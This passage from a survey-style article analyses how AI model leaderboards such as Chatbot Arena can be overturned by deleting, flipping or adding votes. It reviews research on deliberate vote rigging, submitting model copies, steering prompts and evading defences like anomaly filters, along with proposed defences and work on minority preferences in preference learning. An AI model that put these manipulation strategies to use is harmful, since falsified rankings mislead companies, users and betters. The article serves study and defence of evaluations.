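T is never more than √(α(1 − α)). By comparison, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap includes zero if

Δ/σ ≤ 1.96/√N.

Setting α to m/N shows that m deletions can close a gap of at most about √m standard errors. Two deletions can therefore overturn a lead only if it is below about 1.4 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. The 92 deletions on MT-Bench could in principle overturn a lead of more than nine standard errors.

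As N grows, the threshold for statistical significance falls to zero, but T approaches a positive constant. Suppose A wins 51 per cent of a million votes against B. The lead is 20 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation, yet deleting 2 per cent of the votes, all of them wins for A, erases it. With more votes at the same win rate, the share would still be 2 per cent, as with the flips in the 60–40 record.

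For two equal models, the share of votes that must be removed to reverse their order even shrinks as votes accumulate. Chance typically puts one of them about 100 wins ahead after 10,000 votes, or 1 per cent of the total, and about 1,000 ahead after a million, or 0.1 per cent. This can happen without false votes or a poor fit. The ranking's sensitivity to removed votes depends on the ratio of signal to noise, which does not change when more votes of the same kind are collected.

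Near-ties explain much of the result, but deleting relatively few votes could also overturn wider leads on Chatbot Arena. After removing every vote that involved GPT-4-1106-preview, Huang and colleagues had to delete 38 more to change the leader. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models all together, they had to delete 63, or about 3.5 per cent of an average model's votes.

How much this matters depends on what a reader wants from the ranking. A company choosing a model cares about its own future tasks, and visitors' prompts are not a random sample of those tasks. If the order depends on a few dozen prompts, a slightly different mix may well change it.

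### What confidence intervals cover

A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary if the site drew new votes at random from the same population. It does not account for votes that are missing non-randomly, or for changes in who votes and what they ask. The usual calculation also treats votes as independent, although one visitor may cast many.

Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking based on intervals, which it computes by bootstrapping, or refitting the ranking model to many random resamples of the votes. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place. When Huang and colleagues repeated their check on this kind of ranking, changing the group in first place took 29 deletions on Chatbot Arena, 125 on Vision Arena, 160 on WebDev Arena and 92 on MT-Bench. On Search Arena it took 25, fewer than the 61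 needed to change the leader in the plain ranking.

These changes are milder than reversals. On Chatbot Arena, for example, another model joined the tie for first place because two intervals that had been slightly apart now overlapped. Allowing ties replaces the cutoff between first and second place with one between tied and not tied, and some model may be close to that cutoff too.

Broderick and colleagues show that, in a large enough sample, deleting any fixed share of the data can also turn a finding of "no significant difference" into a significant one, because the shift required shrinks with the standard error. In a study of small loans to about 16,500 Mexican households, the loans appeared to lower business profits by 4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Deleting 15 households changed this to a gain of 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55.

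Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model must overtake its neighbour by enough that their 95 per cent intervals no longer overlap. Between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, meeting this test took 19 deletions, while a simple swap took two. Across their data sets and types of tampering, the stricter test took on average 13 times as many changes as a simple swap. These cases favour an attacker, because the researchers chose the boundary in each ranking where the test was closest to succeeding.

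### Deleting, flipping and adding votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues used the same framework, which appeared at ICML 2026, to compare three ways of changing which model ranked first: deleting votes, flipping them, or adding new ones with outcomes of their choice, up to 5 per cent of the data.

| Data | Deletions | Flips | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 | 6 | 21 |
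| Basketball | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | None found |
| Tennis | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| MT-Bench | 92 | 46 | None found |

All of these numbers are upper limits, because a better search might find a smaller set. Huang and colleagues found smaller sets of deletions in four of the seven data sets, and neither study explains the difference. The gap is largest on WebDev Arena, where they needed 18 deletions instead of 179. Flips there are therefore about one and a half times as effective as deletions, rather than the 15 times suggested by the table. A flip does more than a deletion, so if both studies fitted the same model, flipping the two votes that Huang and colleagues deleted would also change the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking, and three flips would not be the minimum.

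The failed searches for additions do not show that those rankings can withstand added votes. As long as the leader is still ahead, a new vote for the runner-up against the leader moves the gap between them by at least half as much as any flip can. Roughly twice as many additions as flips should therefore be enough to change the leader. That is about 24 on WebDev Arena, 50 on Vision Arena and 92 on MT-Bench, all within the 5 per cent limit. The search may have been allowed to add each pairing only once.

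An attacker may not need to choose the outcomes. On Chatbot Arena, nine added votes were also enough when the researchers chose only which models to pair and the higher-rated model won every added vote. Getting such votes onto a live site is a separate problem.

The ranking as a whole was much steadier than its first place. After 30 flips chosen to do the most damage on Chatbot Arena, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was still about 0.985, so only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models had changed order. Removing a model, as a site does when it retires one, had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and its votes, 6.2 per cent of the total, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places.

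### The age of the votes

The Chatbot Arena votes come from a data set released in 2024, and newer models have long since replaced the two versions of GPT-4 at the top. The site, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, had collected about 1.7 million votes by early 2025. The two-vote result therefore doesn't show how secure today's leader is, which depends on the leader's current margin and on how many votes it and its closest rivals have received. Huang and colleagues have published their code, so anyone with the current votes can run the same check.

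## Deliberate manipulation of model leaderboards

An outsider can cast new votes on a live leaderboard, submit more models or choose what to ask, but cannot delete existing votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how well each of these three methods worked on a public set of about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they looked for the changes that would raise its rank the most.

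| Strategy | Limit | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| False votes, each chosen by calculating its effect | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| False votes, chosen by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Honest votes on chosen prompts | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies and chosen prompts together | Both limits | 45 places |

The 45-place gain was unusually large. Combining copies and prompts moved only nine models up more than ten places, compared with 23 for the best voting strategy.

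A high rank brings a company publicity and customers, and some people bet on the rankings. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31*, a page of market data, shows $447,000 of trading in a contract that would pay out if Mistral AI led the leaderboard at noon on December 31, 2025.

### False votes, including votes on rivals

A model's rank depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own, so a vote between two other models can raise its rank. If all models are about equally strong and every pair has met equally often, the influence formula implies that an added win for the target over a rival moves the gap between the two twice as much as a third model's win over that rival, because only the target's own win also raises the target's score. But the site chooses the pairs, and on a large leaderboard the target seldom appears in them.

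*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to compare false votes on the model an attacker wants to promote (the target) with false votes on other models. The simulated attacker took part in 20,000 new contests and knew which models were competing. Voting falsely only when the target appeared raised it by about four places on average, and voting falsely in the other contests as well raised it by about ten. The target appeared in only about 310 of the 20,000 contests, so each vote on it had far more effect than a vote on other models. Even when the target never appeared, votes on other models raised it by five or six places.

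In a less idealized test with 25 models, the attacker sometimes mistook one model for another. The average gain was about five places for an attacker with access to past votes and three for one who knew only the public scores.

Fleisig and colleagues' simple rule is to vote for the target if it appears and otherwise for the weaker model. Wins for the weaker model are upsets, which have a large influence and pull strong models down towards the target. This rule brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight when each vote was chosen for its largest immediate effect. Choosing the best vote at each step is therefore not the best overall strategy, and a cleverer attacker might gain more than either method did.

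In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Chatbot Arena's developers to estimate how much effort an attacker needs if they vote only when the target model appears. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, but the attacker had to go through about 45,000 contests to cast them. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 contests. The last-placed of the 129 models needed only 381 votes to rise four places, partly because low-ranked models had received fewer votes.

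These attackers are Byzantine raters with one handicap, which is that they cannot choose the pairs they judge.

### Copies of other models

If results follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, adding a copy of a model does not change the other models' scores. The copy wins as often as the existing scores predict, so those scores still satisfy the score equations. Copies can have a lasting effect on other models' scores only when results depart from Bradley–Terry.

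Suppose three models, A, B and C, are compared 100 times per pair. B beats A 60–40 and C 55–45, while A beats C 70–30, so B leads A by 115 wins to 110. If someone submits a copy of C that gets the same results as C, A gains 70 wins and B gains 55, which puts A ahead by 180 to 170. Bradley–Terry also moves A ahead of B, because it ranks models by total wins when every pair meets equally often. If B's results against C had fit the Bradley–Terry model, B would have won about 78 of those 100 comparisons, and no number of copies of C would have put A ahead.

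For each target, Fleisig and colleagues found which model would help it most if copied, then added up to ten copies of that model and its results. Most gains were between one and seven places, but one model rose from 19th to fourth.

Similar effects may occur without an attacker. When the researchers removed one family of models, such as all versions of Claude, the remaining models moved by up to four places in the ranking. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some but not all of these shifts.

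### Copies of one's own model

A company can also gain by submitting copies of its own model, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Each copy collects its own votes, which gives the company another chance of a lucky score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* calls this the lottery-ticket effect. If ten companies each submit one equally good model, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies while the others still submit one model each, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36 per cent.

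The copies also give every other model new opponents, which may help or hurt the company. The paper proves that these new opponents change any model's chance of winning by at most the order of 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. With enough models and votes, the lottery-ticket effect is larger than this change for any model that has a realistic but uncertain chance of coming first.

In simulations based on the leaderboard's scores of 1 January 2026, one extra copy raised some models' best rank by seven places or more. Copies helped most on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, where chance affects rankings most. The paper also describes a live experiment by Singh, Nan and colleagues, who submitted identical copies to the site. One copy ranked several places above another, although their confidence intervals overlapped.

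### Prompts that favour one model

A leaderboard score averages over the prompts visitors submit. Extra prompts in an area where a model excels raise its score without any false votes, as the extra programming questions did for chatbot A.

Fleisig and colleagues grouped prompts by language, found the language in which each target model ranked highest, and added up to 10,000 repeats of existing votes in that language. Votes on Hungarian prompts raised Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and votes on Croatian prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. As few as 500 added votes could change a rank. When the researchers instead grouped prompts by whether they involved complexity, creativity, specialist knowledge or mathematics, the largest gain was 14 places.

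### What the offline tests leave out

These experiments repeated existing votes, including any lucky results. A language needed only 20 votes to qualify, and in a sample that small the average model appears less than once. A model that won its only contest could look like the best in that language, and repeating that win thousands of times would give it a large lead. Fleisig and colleagues' regression fits this explanation, since gains from prompting tended to be larger when the chosen language had fewer votes. On a live site, new prompts would produce new results instead of repeating old ones. The test with broader prompt categories is more convincing because most of those categories must contain many more votes.

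The same problem affects copies. The data contain about 67 votes per pair on average, so a recorded win rate between evenly matched models has a standard error of about six percentage points. Choosing the best of 54 models to copy favours those against which the target's recorded win rate is too high by chance, and each copy repeats that error.

Adding ten copies of an average model also adds about 36,000 votes, equal to more than a third of the original data set. On a live site, ordinary visitors would cast these votes, so the attacker would not have to pay for them, but collecting them would take time.

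The number of places a model gains also depends on how crowded the leaderboard is. For false votes, the best predictor of the gain was the number of models up to 50 rating points above the target. A 50-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 57 per cent, so a model just below a cluster of rivals can pass many of them with a small change in score.

When Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of the data set from a quarter to twice the original, manipulating the same share of votes gave about the same gain. The number of votes an attacker needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to the total, as it did for the record of 60 wins to 40. Rises of two or three places took less than 2 per cent of the votes. Arena's text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2 per cent is more than 100,000.

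But a leaderboard's total number of votes may be a poor guide to how many an attacker needs to move one particular model. In Huang, Nasr and colleagues' simulation, the 696 votes that changed first place were 0.04 per cent of all votes but 3.5 per cent of the target model's own. A new model with few votes may therefore take few votes to move, even on a very large leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues did not try any of their strategies on the live site, for ethical reasons, and their main voting results assume that the attacker can tell which models are competing.

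### Attacks with control over the record

Earlier theory considers an attacker who can rewrite votes that the analyst has already collected. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, show how such an attacker can make a chosen item come first. HodgeRank returns scores s if, for every item i,

wins of i − losses of i = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where mᵢⱼ is the number of times i and j met. The attacker picks the scores it wants and looks for a record that satisfies these equations. With 55 models there are 2,970 win counts but only 54 independent equations, so many different records can produce the same scores. For Rank Centrality, the attacker instead looks for a random walk whose long-run share of time at each item matches the target weights.

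Ma and colleagues describe the result as a fixed point, in which the algorithm returns the target ranking from the attacker's record and the attacker has no reason to change the record further. They prove that the attack succeeds against both algorithms when the attacker has complete information. The attack assumes the arbitrary-changes model of contamination, which fits someone who has broken into a database better than someone voting on a website.

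Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, point out that an attacker cannot change a finished match or a ballot already cast. Their attacker can only insert new comparisons during data collection, without knowing how honest voters will vote next. The data are then a mixture of honest and false comparisons, as in Huber contamination, except that the attacker can adapt to the votes so far. Randomly sampling the incoming votes gives little protection, because the sample tends to contain the same mixture.

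The attacker's policy balances the distance from the desired ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, against the effort of fabricating more comparisons. This policy is asymptotically optimal when the attacker has complete knowledge. An attacker with incomplete knowledge plans for unfavourable possibilities and chooses its false comparisons more cautiously. A leaderboard that assigns pairs at random limits the attacker further, because these policies require the attacker to choose both the pair and the winner.

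### Disputed submissions and the operator's replies

In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's developers said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. Public disputes since then have also concerned the models that companies submit. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 labelled experimental, which ranked second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users then noticed that the released version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. The leaderboard's operator tightened its rules and said that Meta had tuned the submitted version to appeal to voters. The ranking therefore applied to a different model from the one people could use, even if every vote was honest.

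*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that a few companies were testing several variants of their models in private. If a company publishes only the best-scoring variant and its private votes count towards the public score, the company benefits from luck. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* notes that collecting fresh votes after release removes this advantage.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others' and had removed 205 of 243 models without explanation. The Decoder reports that the site's operator rejected the study's conclusions. The operator had already committed to consistent sampling rates in a December 2024 policy, which Singh and colleagues believe their inquiries helped prompt.

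### Defences and the corruption they assume

Each defence works only against particular kinds of corruption.

| Defence | Corruption it assumes |
|---|---|
| Verified accounts and vote limits | Byzantine raters who control only a limited number of accounts |
| Anomaly detection | Bad raters whose votes follow a different pattern from honest ones |
| Discarding unlikely results | Sparse outliers with large residuals |
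| Balancing groups of prompts | Honest votes on prompts that an adversary chose from known groups |
| Companies' rankings of their own models | Honest votes that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with extra copies |
| Harmonic weighting | Honest votes, with models that an adversary added |

Verified accounts and vote limits make an attack more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues put the cost of N actions at

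⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (cost of preparation),

where m is the number of actions that the site allows each account. Without any defences, preparation dominates, at about $440. With a limit of 100 actions per account, the 45,000 contests needed to change first place would require 450 accounts. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per contest, or $99,000 in total, though less for models that are easy to recognize. The site already had bot protection and rate limits, and was adding logins and further checks. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that no defence can stop someone who hires enough real people.

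Their anomaly test calculates how likely a user's votes would be if the user had ordinary preferences. It flags the least likely 1 per cent, so about one honest user in 100 is flagged. The test catches crude attacks but can miss attackers who cast mostly ordinary votes. Publishing slightly altered scores makes some of these attackers easier to detect, because anyone who relies on the public ranking will reproduce its errors. However, larger alterations make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

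Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a new vote if the losing model's predicted chance of winning was above a threshold. Even with a threshold of 70 per cent, the attacker gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. When two models are close rivals, neither one's predicted chance of winning reaches the threshold, so the filter keeps votes between them, and those votes can easily change the order. Like trimming, the filter discards honest upsets and so exaggerates the gaps between models.

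Fleisig and colleagues suggest weighting groups of prompts equally to counter manipulation through the choice of prompts. Extra votes on programming questions would make the estimate for that group more precise without increasing its weight. But equal weighting gives votes in small groups great influence. If 100,000 votes were spread across 40 languages, a language with 20 votes would get one-fortieth of the total weight, so each of its votes would count 125 times as much as the average vote. An attacker would need very few false votes in a rare language to shift the overall result. Fixing each group's weight in advance, at its share of a trusted sample of prompts, would reduce this problem.

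They also propose, but have not tested, a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which similar prompts and responses share scores, so that repeating similar comparisons has less and less effect.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* proposes You-Rank-We-Rank, a defence against companies that submit copies of their own models. Each company ranks its own models, and no model may score higher than one its company ranked above it. A company with two copies must choose in advance which to rank first, so it no longer benefits from whichever copy scores higher by luck. With enough models and votes, a company can gain almost nothing by submitting more than one copy of each model.

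If the companies' rankings are correct, this method cannot increase the largest error in the scores. But a company may not know which of its models is better, or may have a reason to misreport. For example, it may list an open-weight model above a closed one so that, if the closed model scores low by chance, the open-weight model does not lose its place on the open-weight leaderboard. A variant ignores the company's ranking when the models' confidence intervals do not overlap. Neither version is guaranteed to stop copies that exploit departures from the Bradley–Terry model, because the copies' contests still affect other models' scores.

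Harmonic weighting comes from Nauru's elections, where a voter's first choice gets one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. Leaderboard voters do not rank every model, so Fleisig and colleagues rank the models by their head-to-head results instead. They multiply each win of the model at rank r by

(1 − β) + β/r,

and then fit the Bradley–Terry model. Setting β to zero gives the ordinary method. With higher values, a low-ranked copy does less damage to the models it beats. The table shows how far copies could still raise the targets.

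| β | Largest gain | Mean gain | Kendall's tau with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to eight but slightly raises the mean gain. At β = 0.5, both the largest and the mean gain fall, and the ranking stays closer to the original than at β = 0.75. Full harmonic weighting makes the average model easier to promote than no weighting does.

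The method also favours models that are already ahead. At β = 0.75, a win by the top model counts as 1 and a win by the runner-up as 0.625. Even if the two have beaten each other equally often, the weighting gives the top model a lead of 0.47 in log-odds, or odds of 1.6 to 1. Fleisig and colleagues tested harmonic weighting only against added copies, so its effect on false votes and chosen prompts is unknown.

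## Telling corrupted labels from minority preferences

A filter that discards unlikely votes treats disagreement as a sign of corruption. But a vote can also be unlikely because the voter wants something different from most people. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer A to B with probability 0.9, and the other 20 per cent prefer B with probability 0.9. A then wins a share of

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

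If everyone prefers A with probability 0.9 but 20 per cent of labels flip at random, A wins with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, which is also 0.74.

If the minority's scores are the majority's with the signs reversed, their answers have the same distribution on every pair as those of raters who share the majority's preferences but answer backwards. The analyst then can't tell the two cases apart from pooled anonymous comparisons, however many they collect.

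An estimator that corrects for 20 per cent flips turns an observed win rate of 0.74 back into 0.9, a score gap of 2.197. This is correct if the labels were flipped. If 20 per cent of raters instead hold an equally strong opposite preference, the estimate describes only the majority. The average gap across all raters is then 0.6 × 2.197, or 1.318, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives 1.046.

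Trimming has a similar effect. Of every 100 votes in the split population, 26 are for B, with 18 from the minority and 8 from the majority. Trimming 20 per cent of the votes deletes 20 of those 26. On average, this removes 69 per cent of the minority's votes and 8 per cent of the majority's.

Methods that invert a rater's answers go further and count the minority's votes for B as votes for A. The model of Hosseini and colleagues assumes that all experts judge by the same goal, so a sincere expert with a different goal looks adversarial.

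### The arguments for and against filtering

The argument for filtering is that false labels do damage, and an attacker with a fifth of the accounts can produce exactly the same record as a sincere fifth of the population. An analyst who never removes consistent dissenters therefore also keeps every consistent attacker. Some questions also have right answers, such as which of two programs runs, and a minority view on those is an error.

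Many preference questions, however, have no right answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) cites evidence that disagreement in preference data often comes from vague tasks, different tastes in style, or refusals, rather than from mistakes. Filtering can also produce what looks like evidence that it was correct. After trimming, A has 74 of the remaining 80 votes, so the data look more consistent and the deleted votes look more like errors.

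Saravanan and colleagues distinguish three responses to disagreement among raters: remove it as noise, personalize the system, or ask the raters for more information. They prove that any test based only on anonymous two-way choices can pick the wrong response at least half the time.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects raters' answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity or the criterion the rater was told to apply. In the paper's main example, a chatbot advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Those from high-income families would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less.

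Suppose that 80 per cent of users are high-income and the rest are low-income, and that the information lowers each high-income user's utility by one unit and raises each low-income user's by ten. If everyone votes for what suits them, 80 per cent of votes go against the information, although it raises average utility by 1.2. If low-income users gained only one unit, the votes would be the same but the information would lower average utility by 0.6, so the votes do not determine which option is better on average.

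Pooled comparisons can hide a minority's strong preference, even under the Bradley–Terry model, in which people with stronger preferences vote more consistently. If 80 per cent of raters favour A by a gap of 0.619 and 20 per cent favour B by a gap of 4, A wins 52.4 per cent of comparisons, just as it would if everyone favoured A by 0.094. Yet the average gap in the split population favours B by 0.305. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons cannot identify the ranking by average score under any continuous preference curve.

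With a balanced schedule, the pooled fit ranks items by Borda count instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters always choose the option they value more, an item's Borda count is its percentile in each rater's own utilities, averaged over raters. An item that benefits one rater enormously therefore gets no more credit from that rater than any other first-place item would. If hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every item's utility, the Borda ranking still matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings can differ when raters disagree more about some items than others.

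Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones 1, but medium summaries rank first because they win 50.3 per cent of their comparisons against each of the other lengths.

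The schedule of comparisons also matters more when raters differ. Extra honest comparisons do not change the ranking the fit approaches with unlimited data if everyone shares the same Bradley–Terry scores, but they can if there are two types of rater. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two.

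They also examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using scores inferred from how often each political group chose each answer. For 306 questions, changing how often answers were sampled could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could alter the top answer.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of a single number. In one version the scores are normally distributed, and a network predicts their mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that a beats b is

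Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response whose results stay close to even against both strong and weak rivals gets a large s. A second version, called categorical, predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The models were not given the criterion used for each pair. For the normal version, r² (the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain) was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower value on the combined labels shows that the method detected the conflict between the two criteria.

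The next test used pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. The cautious variants score each response by the first percentile of its score distribution.

| Model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
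| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method measures disagreement but does not identify its cause. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random errors of judgement as hidden context too, and the two populations that give A 74 per cent of the votes would produce the same fitted distributions. Caution is not always the right response to disagreement. Most users lose one unit of utility when the Pell Grant information is included, so the first percentile of its utility is below zero, the value of leaving it out. A rule that uses the first percentile to block jailbreaks would also block this information.

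### What further evidence can separate the cases

Three explanations of the 74 per cent record predict different results once the analyst collects more than pooled votes.

| Observation | 20% of labels flip at random | 20% of raters answer backwards | 20% of raters prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of votes | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Two different raters disagree | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| One rater, asked twice, disagrees with the first answer | 38% | 18% | 18% |
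| Errors on a question with an obvious answer | A fifth of everyone's answers | Nearly all answers from a fifth of raters | Almost none |

Asking raters the same question twice separates random flips from lasting differences between raters. Suppose a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and τ is the variance, across raters, of each rater's average answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two raters disagree exceeds the rate at which one rater gives two different answers by exactly τ/2. Here the difference is 20 percentage points, large enough that asking a hundred raters twice would usually reveal it. The method fails if raters remember and repeat their first answer, because a random slip then looks like a lasting preference. It also cannot distinguish a sincere minority from people who misread the instructions or colluded, since all of them answer consistently.

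A 50–50 record may mean that raters disagree, that each is unsure, or that nobody has a preference and the form forces a choice. Adding a "no preference" button shows how many raters have no preference, but not whether they see a tie or are refusing to judge.

If an analyst knows which rater gave each answer, they can group raters by taste. For each rater, Wu and colleagues compute every item's wins minus losses, which is much less noisy than the full list of answers. They then cluster raters with similar results and fit separate scores to each cluster. But with two types of rater, 1,000 raters and 1,000 items, the constants in their guarantee require about 340,000 comparisons from each rater. Clustering also doesn't show whether the members of a group are sincere.

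Checking a rater's consistency across related items helps tell corrupted labels from minority preferences when the rater's errors are indiscriminate. Someone who answers everything backwards will also prefer gibberish to a clear answer, whereas someone with minority tastes will agree with the majority on most questions. But a paid voter who lies only about one client's product disagrees with the majority only on that product, as a sincere fan of it would. Telling those two apart requires evidence from outside the comparisons, such as account histories.

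Choices among three or more items can reveal types of rater that choices between two items hide. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers raters whose scores are weighted sums of a response's features. If half the raters have weights β and half have −β, every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone guessed. Suppose one half scores three items at 2.197, 0 and −2.197, and the other half gives them the reverse scores. When asked to pick one of the three, the raters choose the items 45, 10 and 45 per cent of the time, while guessers would choose each a third of the time.

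Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that a single three-way choice from each of infinitely many raters identifies the whole distribution of weights, provided that the features vary enough and raters' tastes are independent of the responses they see. Independence is doubtful on a leaderboard where visitors write their own prompts. The theorem also assumes that every choice reflects the rater's own weights, so a rater who picks the worst of three by mistake is counted as a member of another type.

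Stated reasons are weak evidence, because an attacker can invent them and, as Wu found, honest annotators may defend choices they never made.

Gold pairs, which have known right answers, can expose raters who answer backwards or carelessly, but questions of taste or values have no right answers. Treating pairs with strong agreement as gold would be worse, because it would define the minority as wrong.

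### Using linked answers to include the minority

Linking answers to raters can also correct the estimated average. Shirali and colleagues use two answers from the same person to estimate the variance V of the score gap across raters. They then replace the usual win probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the average gap, with

σ(Δ) + ½σ″(Δ)V.

This approximation works if raters differ only moderately, but in the 80–20 example they differ too much. Even with the exact variance, the formula gives an average gap of 1.90, which is further from the true value of 1.318 than the uncorrected estimate of 1.046.

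If every type of rater labels every pair, and the types are equally common and answer independently, their average score gap between A and B can be recovered exactly. The probability that all types choose A, divided by the probability that all choose B, is the product of their individual odds. The logarithm of this ratio is the sum of their score gaps, and dividing it by the number of types gives the average. The method uses only unanimous pairs, but every type has equal influence on which pairs are unanimous.

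Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss that trains a policy directly must ignore the pairs on which types disagree. This can waste most of the data. If each of ten types is equally likely to prefer either option, independently of the others, only about one pair in 512 gets a unanimous label. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

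### Which groups lose when votes are pooled

Chidambaram and colleagues used simulated users to measure how much accuracy is lost by pooling different groups' choices. In one test, each user had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and chose between phrases from a personality questionnaire. In the other, users answered opinion-poll questions according to the recorded views of four countries. The table shows the accuracy of one model trained with DPO on everyone's choices and of models trained separately on each group's choices.

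| Group | Share of users | Pooled model | Group's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality 1 | 30% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Personality 2, the opposite of 1 | 30% | 51.2% | 77.3% |
| Personality 3 | 40% | 66.6% | 71.0% |
| Britain | 15% | 68.1% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia | 20% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 30% | 75.4% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 35% | 75.4% | 77.9% |

The two opposed personalities cancelled each other out, so the pooled model did little better than guessing for 60 per cent of users. In the country data, the losses were small and did not depend on group size. Pakistan, the largest group, lost slightly more than Britain, the smallest. In these tests, a group's losses depended most on how directly its preferences conflicted with those of other groups.

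The proposed remedy, EM-DPO, estimates the probability that each user belongs to each type and trains one model per type on votes weighted by those probabilities. When each user made a single choice, its accuracy for the two opposed personalities was 51.5 and 55.0 per cent with two-way choices, and 58.4 per cent for both with three-way choices. These results are an improvement, but they are still far below those of the models trained on known groups.

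When one model must serve everyone, a further step gives more weight to whichever group has the largest regret, which is the reward a group loses by not having its own model. In the country data, the largest regret was 1.73 with this step, compared with 3.18 for pooled DPO.

Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF using three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on pooled labels ranked 89.6 per cent of test pairs the same way as the average of the three types' scores, compared with 93.9 per cent for one trained on unanimous labels. For policies trained directly on the labels, the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 per cent. The researchers obtained unanimous labels by drawing new ones for each pair until the three types agreed, and the comparison does not count the discarded labels.

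These experiments measure what groups lose through pooling, but none applies an outlier filter to real raters and records whose votes it removes. The 69 and 8 per cent that trimming removes in the 80–20 example show how uneven the removal could be, but these figures depend on the example's assumptions.

### Strategy-proof aggregation and its price

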